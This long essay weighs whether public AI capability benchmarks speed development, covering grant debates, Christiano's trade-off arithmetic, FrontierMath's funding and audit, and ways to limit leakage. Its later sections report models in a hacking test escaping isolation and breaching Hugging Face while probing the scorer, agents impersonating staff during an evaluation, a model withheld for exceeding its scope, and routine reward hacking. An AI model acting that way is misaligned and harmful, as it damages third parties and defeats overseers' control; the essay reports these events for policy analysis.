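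This comparison was designed to detect gaming, and its results are reassuring on that point, although Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work. It is much weaker evidence on whether benchmarks speed up progress. If optimizing for a coding benchmark made models better at everything, scores would rise on both groups of tests and the gap between them would stay small, but the gap would also stay small if the optimizing achieved nothing. The unreported benchmarks were public too, so developers could have worked on them without saying so.

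Translation offers a promising comparison between languages, because translating into Irish and translating into Slovene are similar tasks with different amounts of data. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) reports a very strong correlation, 0.88, between the datasets available for a language and the number of Google Scholar results for research on translating it. But translation could improve more slowly or more quickly than the number of papers grows. The datasets were also largely training data, which would help even without shared benchmarks. Factors other than datasets may also explain the amount of research. The survey suggests that regional projects and funding in Europe may be why research on Irish and Slovene grew more than their resources would predict.

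AI systems are still poor at learning continually over long periods, and Nguyen suggests that this may be partly because the skill has no strong benchmark. This is plausible, since a developer can't easily improve a skill through repeated trials when each test takes months. But that difficulty would slow progress with or without a public benchmark, because a laboratory's own engineers also have to wait for the results. To support the claim, someone would need to build a good benchmark for continual learning and see whether progress sped up.

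### Whether laboratories would have built their own tests

People who build benchmarks for safety reasons often defend their work by arguing that the leading laboratories learn little about where to improve from one more public test, because they already have large private collections of tests. They add that outsiders, who have no such collections, learn a lot from it.

The argument is strongest for a skill that customers already pay for, at a company that can afford its own tests. The search companies that would have paid for their own collections to stay on schedule are an example. But having the money to build a test is different from already having the test, and the delay depends on how long the company would take to build one. It can be written roughly as

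months saved = d × (1 − s)

where d is the number of months before the laboratory would have had an equally good test of its own, and s is its speed of progress on that skill in the meantime, as a fraction of its speed with the test. If a laboratory would have needed six months and would have worked at half speed until then, the public benchmark saved it three months. If it would have worked at 90 per cent of full speed, the benchmark saved it about 18 days.

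For a university group or a new company, d could be many years, as it was for the academics who relied on TREC. This matters less if only a few rich laboratories are close to building powerful AI, but more if those laboratories take up ideas from everyone else, as the search companies did.

A private test also can't replace a public ranking as a target. An engineer can use a private score to choose between two versions of a model, but customers and competitors never see it. If a company works on a skill mainly because a rival has just published a higher score, even a good private test won't provide that motive. OpenAI's release of SWE-bench Verified suggests that even a leading laboratory had some use for a shared test, but it doesn't show that OpenAI learned anything from it that it couldn't have learned from its private tests.

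Critics can also object that the argument covers only the effect of adding one more benchmark. Each test may add almost nothing to the hundreds that exist, even though all of them together have made a large difference. Someone deciding whether to build a particular test can reasonably consider only what it adds, but a foundation that pays for 20 tests of the same neglected skill needs to consider their combined effect, because together they may give developers feedback they were missing.

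The substitution argument is least convincing for a skill that laboratories want to improve but don't know how to measure. A test of such a skill is useful to outsiders and developers for the same reason, so d is likely to be large. Well-made tests of open-ended research may be an example.

### A study that could answer the question

A funder could estimate how much releasing benchmarks speeds up progress by paying for a set of new ones on different skills, releasing a random half immediately, and keeping the rest secret for a year. Every few months, it would run the newest models on all of them. If scores rose by 30 points over the year on the released benchmarks and 24 on the secret ones, release would have added six points. Scores on the secret benchmarks would have risen by two points a month, so those six points would equal about three months of progress.

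The choice of which tests to release has to be random, because organisers may choose skills that are about to improve anyway, and the benchmark would be credited with that improvement. The funder would also have to release the tests without training data, or the study would measure the effect of both. To keep the unreleased tests secret, it would need companies to agree not to store the questions when their models answer them.

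The number of tests needed is a harder problem. If the yearly rise on a test typically varies by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to its release, chance could easily produce a 13-point difference between two groups of ten tests, making the six-point effect hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the funder would need about 100 tests in each group, which would be very expensive. Smaller tests in a single field would be cheaper. Translation tests for 200 languages with few speakers might be feasible, although a result about translation may not hold for programming.

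The funder would still miss any effect that spreads from one skill to another. If releasing a debugging test also makes models better at a secret test of writing new code, the gap in improvement between the two tests will understate the released test's effect. Choosing unrelated skills reduces this problem, and the funder could estimate what remains by releasing many tests in some fields and none in others. But if benchmarks speed up AI mainly by attracting investment, the money would raise scores in every field. Comparing tests would not reveal that, so researchers would have to study investors, for example by showing them pitches that differ only in the benchmark scores.

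## Whether the benefits outweigh the speed-up

In 2023, Open Philanthropy decided to fund benchmarks that the person running the programme expected to bring superhuman AI closer. By July 2024 it had made $25 million in grants. People on both sides of the decision wrote down their reasons, a few with numbers, and some of what they said can now be checked against the events of the past three years.

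### The call for agent benchmarks

Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would show whether agents built from language models were about to replace people in large professions, cause destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Most benchmarks at the time consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. The few that tested agents mostly used games or simple web errands, and even a perfect score on those would not have shown that an agent could do a serious job.

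Open Philanthropy's grants would range from about $300,000 to $3 million. The best proposals would take their tasks from real professions, include some that take an expert hours, and produce scores that rise gradually as agents improve. Open Philanthropy cited the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's idea of asking an AI system to make a million dollars as an example of an obviously important task. It hoped that high scores would make sceptics take the risks more seriously and that low scores would reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon.

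The same features would make the tests useful to developers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a "plausible argument" that the benchmarks could do harm by speeding up dangerous AI, but concluded that "the risks, while real, were outweighed by the benefits".

### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, wanted to check that she wasn't falling for the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of many people can take a risky step alone. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A funder can guard against this by asking what the others think.

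In September 2023, Cotra sent a short survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy organisations and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. Thirty replied. Her main question was whether the funding call would do more good than harm, leaving aside other uses of the money and time.

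| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority (25 of the 47) would still have been favourable. A bigger concern is that Cotra chose the 47 herself and told them in the same email that she thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

Support was also less firm than it appears in the table. When Cotra asked respondents for their first instinct, only 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. "Positive" meant only that respondents were about as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster who chose "Positive", said he wasn't confident the call would do more good than harm, and that there was about an even chance Cotra had something better to do with her time.

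Still, these people had every reason to take acceleration seriously, and only one of them leaned against the plan. This is good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against her colleagues' views, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since they had probably read the same arguments and none of them had data on how much benchmarks speed up AI.

### Two reservations

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea". He accepted that people need to see what AI systems can do, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real dangers and make everyone feel safer than they were. Even if the tests worked, he saw no workable plan for responding when they detected dangerous capabilities. He wanted people to work immediately on hard limits to capabilities instead. Tests might help to set those limits and check that developers kept to them.

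*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how tests can create false reassurance. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, add that developers often count on seeing a milder ability before a dangerous one, which would give them time to prepare, but nobody has shown that abilities must arrive in that order or far enough apart.

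Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit that hosts online forums about AI risk, leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much of the money would go into making agents better. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project to train a leading model on many games, but that training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. He was also more confident than many colleagues that slowing AI down is good.

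Habryka's worry is about how grant money is spent, so a funder can address it by refusing to pay for large training runs. Soares's worry is harder to address, because a funder that insists on a well-made test still can't make governments or companies act on the results.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for this kind of measurement in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested language models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He encouraged the team to publish more of its tasks and results, and even details of how its agents worked if these were hard to separate from the results. Christiano is married to Cotra and was one of the 30 respondents to her survey, so his essay and the survey aren't fully independent.

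Christiano thought that the greatest danger over the next few years was surprise. Companies that underestimate their systems will spend too little on precautions. For example, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company can go wrong if it assumes that its model can't distinguish tests from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident came first. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

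On the other side, he counted two costs. People who learn that AI is more capable than they thought may invest more in it, and researchers who learn where models fail may improve them faster. He had several reasons for thinking these costs were modest:

- The people pushing AI forward were already working about as hard as they could, and were starting to run short of chips and trained staff.
- They also knew the models well from daily use, so published results would mostly inform outsiders.
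- Progress depends on many things, including hardware, talent, funding and customer demand, so no single one of them can make a huge difference.
- Researchers tend to find useful tricks without help from published tests. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it helps to have a model write out its reasoning.

Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides, but called this a wild guess. The ratio depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the information, and Soares doubted that anyone would. If people were a fifth as likely to act as Christiano assumed, the benefits would be one to two times as large as the downsides.

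### Days lost now and regained later

Christiano also argued that some of the lost time can be recovered. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models but, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents, so there were still cheap ways to improve agents. If developers made these improvements early, the field would not rush to make them all at once later.

Suppose a benchmark brings powerful AI one day closer through this kind of early work. Let c be the fraction of that day that comes back as slower progress later, and let m be the value of a later day compared with a day now. Then

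net value = c × m − 1

Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 and m about 2, which makes the net value zero. He thought a later day is worth more because researchers will by then be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and because officials will be paying more attention. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for c, and thought m could be well above 2.

| Fraction regained (c) | Net value if m = 2 | Net value if m = 4 |
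|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 day | −1 day |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 day |
| 0.9 | +0.8 days | +2.6 days |

The result is positive whenever c is greater than 1/m. So a person who fears powerful AI could welcome some kinds of acceleration without contradiction, and two people with slightly different guesses about c could disagree about whether a speed-up is harmful. The table leaves out the value of the information, which Christiano would also count.

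He pointed out that c must average zero across all the causes of progress, since speeding everything up by one day just makes AI arrive a day sooner. So if c is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others. He thought it was positive for most software and well below zero for producing more and better chips. A benchmark's c therefore depends on how it speeds up progress. If it leads a few engineers to improve agents, c might be 0.5. If investors pay for a new chip factory because of impressive scores, c might be −0.25, and with m at 2 the net value would be −1.5 days, which is worse than losing a day.

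One reader of the essay objected that c could be low for agents too, because people who practise building agents now will build better ones when stronger models arrive. Christiano had heard the general idea that early progress creates momentum, but he thought the previous ten years were evidence against it.

His ratio of five to ten already allows for some recovered time, so it is sensitive to c. For instance, if he assumed c = 0.4 and m = 2, each day of speed-up would mean a net loss of 0.2 days. If c were really 0.1, the loss would be 0.8 days, four times as much, and the benefits would be only 1.25 to 2.5 times the loss.

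### How the assumptions have aged

The case for a high c has weakened since 2023. Christiano's rule was that c is lower where investment is already high, and agents are no longer neglected now that money is going into training environments for them. m has probably fallen too, because some of the later days he described have arrived. Governments are paying more attention, and researchers can already study systems that break into real computers. With c at 0.1 and m at 1.5, each day of speed-up loses 0.85 days. A benchmark that did little harm by speeding up agents in 2023 could do considerably more harm today.

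He also assumed that recent progress had not depended much on researchers knowing in detail what models could and couldn't do. Developers had mainly made their models larger and more efficient, so he expected better tests to speed up progress mostly by attracting interest and money. This describes the years before 2023 reasonably well, but 2025 and 2026 less so. Barber and Denain call reinforcement learning environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. Benchmarks help developers decide which environments to buy.

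Advice that Anthropic gave engineers in January 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic wrote that when a stronger model comes out, teams without their own evaluations face weeks of testing, while competitors that have them can upgrade in days. It added that evaluations provide "metrics researchers can optimize against". The advice is about tests that a team writes for its own product, so it shows that detailed measurement speeds up development, but not that the measurement has to be public.

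Part of the premise still holds. SemiAnalysis argued in January 2026 that major gains were coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, which is still a form of scaling. The leading companies can also write many of the tests they need. One more public benchmark probably speeds them up more than Christiano assumed, but nobody knows by how much. If the harm from the speed-up is twice what he thought, the benefits are still 2.5 to 5 times as large, but if it is ten times what he thought, the benefits at most equal the harm.

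Another of Christiano's claims has held up less well. He thought that agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of AI because they work in steps that people can read and judge. He thought they might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking. Habryka replied that developers would probably train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, which would make them much harder to oversee. Developers have since moved largely in that direction, and reward hacking is now a routine problem. Christiano's ratio didn't depend on this claim, but the claim was part of why he worried so little about speeding up agents in particular.

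### Who the measurements are for

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, asked supporters of capability benchmarks to explain why they count as safety work. Knowing how good models are at machine learning didn't help his own research much. He wondered whether the scores were meant for legislators, or perhaps for police deciding when to raid a data centre. He could easily see how such a benchmark would show someone building an AI to do machine learning research where to improve it. Tests for knowledge about biological weapons puzzled him less, because companies can use them to make their products safer.

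People have defended shared benchmarks in several ways. Any rule that restricts AI above some level of capability needs a way to measure that level. Many officials doubt that AI will matter much, but they might still agree to a law that takes effect only if models reach a certain score. People who predict rapid progress can also use benchmarks to build a record of being right. Others have argued that companies already have private tests.

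All of these answers depend on someone outside the companies changing their mind. One person suggested asking politicians which hypothetical result would persuade them. Another doubted that politicians could predict this, and thought many tests were really aimed at sceptics in the technology industry. But a test designed to convince sceptics that AI is powerful will also convince investors.

Steiner's question is strongest for benchmarks in software engineering and AI research, where nearly the same information would alarm a regulator and help a developer. The answer about legal thresholds seems the best he received, but it justifies a test only if a government or company is likely to adopt a threshold and keep to it.

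### Grants to people who build agents

Critics later objected that Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, was supporting people whose main work made AI more capable. It had given Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark to test agents on software engineering. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the project, had helped create SWE-bench, and his stated aim was to build intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy had also given Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Graham Neubig, who led that project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source software agent.

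Open Philanthropy had anticipated part of this. It excluded proposals whose main purpose was to design better agents, but accepted that some projects would also improve agents, because a benchmark shows what current models can do only if it is run with a capable agent. Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme, told applicants in a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

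One defender of the grants argued that it can be sensible to pay someone for useful work even if they also do harmful work. The funder risks subsidising the harmful work, but it can at least see whether the benchmark it paid for is any good. He also thought that developers could probably have used some other test as a target, while the public would gain a view of agents it would otherwise lack. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, mostly because he expected many such benchmarks to be disappointing.

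The people best able to build a realistic test of agents are often the people who build agents, so a funder can't easily avoid them. How the benchmark is used after its release matters more than who builds it. SWE-bench, for example, has aided both assessment and training. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists it among the tests that companies use to judge a model's ability to act on its own. It has also served as the template for large collections of training tasks.

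### Whether results change decisions

In 2025, Open Philanthropy put out a second funding call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which offered $200,000 to $5 million per project. The funder had concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. A commenter replied that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure hacking and AI research skills, could not support any conclusion that mattered for a decision. Open Philanthropy answered that the tests were useful but imperfect, that companies and policy proposals already relied on them, and that they needed to become harder and more robust.

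People debated this again on an online forum in February 2026. Supporters said that benchmarks improve forecasts, show which defences people need to build, and could help countries verify a treaty. Critics replied that nobody with power pays attention to benchmarks. They argued that companies had released models that might have crossed thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had been able to stop the companies. One critic thought that only an obvious leap in ability or a frightening accident would change policy, and that until then benchmarks would intensify competition, give companies better measurements and attract investment.

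Later events don't support the claim that results change nothing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its risk framework. The version it released to the public in September refused advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI went further in November, tightening its default restrictions in response to test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran unauthorised code in 53.5 per cent of attempts on a test built from recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It failed against fully protected targets, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI admitted that the new restrictions hinder some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than its predecessor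 even for permitted cyber work. Its willingness to accept these drawbacks shows that it did not ignore the test results.

OpenAI still released the model. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. Before expanding the model's use inside the company, OpenAI further isolated its research systems and set up a central system to monitor and stop the model's tasks. In these cases the results changed the conditions of use, but they didn't stop the company from using or selling the model.

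This is roughly how companies say their frameworks are meant to work. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds above which a model would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Releasing a model that has crossed one therefore doesn't prove that the company ignored the result. That depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which a capability score doesn't measure.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because the model wasn't good enough at keeping to its assigned scope and authorisation, or at telling users what it had done. The case shows that testing can stop a release, but it is weak evidence about capability benchmarks because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than excessive capability. OpenAI also uses test results to sell its models. When it released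 GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, it advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's record gives the critics better evidence. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company can learn from an accurate test that it has reached a threshold, but the result matters much less if the company can change what it promised to do at that point. Soares worried about this in 2023, when he wrote that he saw no workable plan for reacting to bad news.

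### Private tests and public benchmarks

Most of the results that changed decisions came from developers' own evaluations or from private tests by firms they work with. OpenAI ran the browser test internally, and the security firm Irregular ran another evaluation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. These cases show that measuring capability can be useful, but they are weaker evidence for funding public benchmarks, because OpenAI might have made the same decisions without them.

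The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. A developer can compare a new model with one already considered safe, often using public benchmarks such as SWE-bench or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions related to dangerous knowledge. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer may need no further tests. Otherwise, the developer can test for a particular skill that experts think is holding attackers back, or simulate much of an attack and measure how much the model helps. Public benchmarks are most useful in the simple early comparison, while decisions about the strongest models tend to need more elaborate work.

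Outsiders depend on public tests more than companies do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. They often share one limited connection, which companies can withdraw because access is voluntary. The head of one testing firm said that to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. If outsiders can't afford to build good tests or don't get enough time to run them, the public gains much less from measurement than Christiano hoped.

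### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a capability test did direct harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced so that the test would show their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

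ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* identifies the test as ExploitGym, a publicly hosted benchmark that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI first said the models were looking for information they could use to cheat on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Under either explanation, the pursuit of a benchmark score led to a break-in at another company.

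Neither Christiano's list of downsides nor his trade-off in days includes this kind of harm. Both are about AI arriving sooner, whereas the breach would have been harmful even if the test had not sped up AI at all. ARC Evals had already acknowledged that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and its *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a group it appointed to advise on its riskiest work and criticise it publicly if necessary. When people raised this danger in 2023, Christiano answered that ARC's tests of GPT-4 were much less likely to end in disaster than the release of the model itself.

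That comparison was sensible for GPT-4, which failed at most of what such a disaster would require. It doesn't apply to the 2026 tests, in which OpenAI ran stronger models, one of them not yet released, with fewer safeguards than customers would encounter. Testers have to remove some safeguards to measure dangerous abilities accurately, so in this respect testing a model can be more dangerous than using it.

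A private hacking test with the same models and weak isolation could have gone wrong in the same way, but a popular public benchmark encourages more developers to run dangerous tests and to repeat them with every new model. If each run had a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape, 50 independent runs would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. OpenAI can reduce this risk with the stricter network controls and closer monitoring it promised after the incident.

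The breach also produced information before a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the breach as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a check of whether the model declines to exploit a planted opportunity while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. The critic who said in February that only a frightening accident would change anything could fairly point out that this accident had more visible effects than any benchmark score. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models after a series of such incidents, and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

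Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. The measurements were therefore informative, as Christiano hoped, but OpenAI's precautions were too weak for the abilities those measurements indicated.

Smaller organisations face the same problem with less money and staff. *Our latest work* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an outside group's alignment evaluation. The agents reached no private data. Anyone funding a new test of dangerous abilities now has to consider whether its operators can contain the models.

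## Ways to measure capabilities while limiting the speed-up

Benchmarks speed up AI development in four ways, by giving developers a target, feedback, training tasks and scores to show investors. A benchmark's organisers can weaken these effects through their choices about who sees the tasks, who runs the models and what to publish. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a set of slides about Open Philanthropy's 2023 funding calls, suggests that in some cases not releasing a benchmark can reduce this risk. But if developers can't see a test, other scientists usually can't check it either.

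### Private tests with published scores

Private questions, like NIST's secret test data, stop developers from training on the test itself, but developers can still train on similar tasks. If the organisers test only finished models, developers also get little feedback, because an engineer can't work out from one score per release which of fifty changes helped. Companies can still compete over the published scores and show them to investors.

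Keeping questions secret is hard when the models run on a company's own computers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by entering unpublished mathematics problems into the companies' web apps. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. That rule is strict, since many companies offer settings that stop them from storing questions, but outsiders have to trust the companies to honor those settings.

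### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped design original problems with answers that a program could check, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post that drew attention to the funding arrangement, expresses the belief that most of them thought the questions and answers would stay fully private.

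OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 and was to receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else.

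Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship. It asked before the November announcement, but the public learned of the sponsorship only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Contributors and other readers objected that mathematicians had unknowingly helped an AI company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments and wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch says its agreement did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. These accounts can both be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu says Epoch told some mathematicians that there was a sponsor, but didn't do so systematically.

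OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on data without noticing. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Other critics worried more about feedback, because a company that holds the questions and answers can score every experimental model without waiting for Epoch to run the test. The verbal agreement covered training but not this kind of testing.

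FrontierMath probably did not give OpenAI much useful feedback early on, though. Small experimental models would have failed nearly every problem. Even if a model solved a quarter of the 290 problems, the measured difference between two versions of it would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or less if both versions failed mostly the same problems.

Epoch withheld some solutions from OpenAI so that it could check whether access had inflated OpenAI's scores. This held-out set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

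Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later comparison using GPT-5.4 Pro. The comparison includes Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch added in 2025.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the left column. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did worse on the left-column problems. Large-scale memorisation therefore looks unlikely, but with only 53 held-back problems in the lower tiers, the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of less than about 15 points.

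### FrontierMath's errors and saturation

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42 per cent. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

According to 量子位, Epoch began its audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing models. Few other organisations could have noticed the errors, because few had the solutions. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee quick correction. OpenAI published its review of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the test, while FrontierMath's corrections came 19 months after its announcement. But outsiders who suspected errors in SWE-bench could have checked it themselves.

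The hidden errors also made low scores harder to interpret. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated a limit on what existing models could solve, even with many attempts. Epoch took ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran GPT-5 on each one 100 more times, but no answer was marked correct. Some of those problems may have had a wrong official answer, so the result doesn't show that all ten were beyond the model.

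In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 and called the test saturated. The best score 14 months earlier had been about 5 per cent. The new score matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. 量子位 reports that Astra also solved the last problem no model had solved before, and that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

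OpenAI's access probably explains little of this rise. Anthropic didn't have the solutions, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 per cent in OpenAI's table. The benchmark could still have encouraged both companies to work on mathematics, since both could see the scores.

### Tests run by a third party

A developer that runs a private test itself can choose favourable conditions. OpenAI ran o3 on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems.

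If an outside body runs every model in the same way, readers don't have to guess whether a special set-up raised one model's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI advertised the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, not the one from the organisers' neutral set-up.

A third party can also limit feedback by allowing each company only a few runs, or by hiding small changes in the score, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does. But third parties need funding, which may come from the companies whose models they evaluate. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath, whose cost one forum commenter roughly estimated at $400,000 to $2 million. xAI also paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and says it publishes results however the model performs.

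As long as the scores are public, companies can still compete over them and show them to investors. A third party could largely prevent this by reporting the scores only to a regulator, but other scientists would then learn almost nothing. That might be acceptable for a test of weapons skills, but it is harder to justify for mathematics.

### Competitions with fresh questions

Sculley and colleagues, who work or have worked at Kaggle, think no published, fixed benchmark can be safe from leaks. They want organisers to keep writing new questions and to test many systems on them at the same time.

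In the safest designs, the answers don't exist while teams are building their systems. For CAFA 5, a contest in predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams submitted predictions, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize organisers froze entries for three months, then tested them on software issues posted on GitHub during that time.

Models can score much lower on fresh questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on it, but 39 per cent on a version OpenAI built from the previous three months' flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The models may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the new version is internal to OpenAI.

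Competitions still attract effort towards a target, which Kaggle's supporters see as an advantage. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to predict how fast mRNA vaccines degrade, in which entrants improved predictions by 25 per cent within four weeks. Another example is First Proof, in which a group of mathematicians posed ten challenges and revealed the solutions afterwards. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected AI companies to "put this much labor into it".

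Even careful organisers can accidentally leave clues to the answers. In a Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so entrants could work out the answers from the timestamps. Kaggle can prevent another kind of leak by running entries on computers with no network connection, but companies would have to hand over their models, which the leading ones are unlikely to do.

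Once the questions are out, nobody can repeat the contest on equal terms, which is a drawback for science. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they would rather have a trustworthy result than one that others can reproduce exactly. Organisers can still make some comparison between years by running last year's best system on this year's questions.

### Delayed and partial release

Organisers can also keep a test secret and publish it later. Scores on Tier 4 rose from 5 per cent to saturation in 14 months, so a one-year delay would have kept its problems out of training for most of the period when they were useful. After publication, outsiders could have checked the answers, though too late for anyone who had already acted on the scores.

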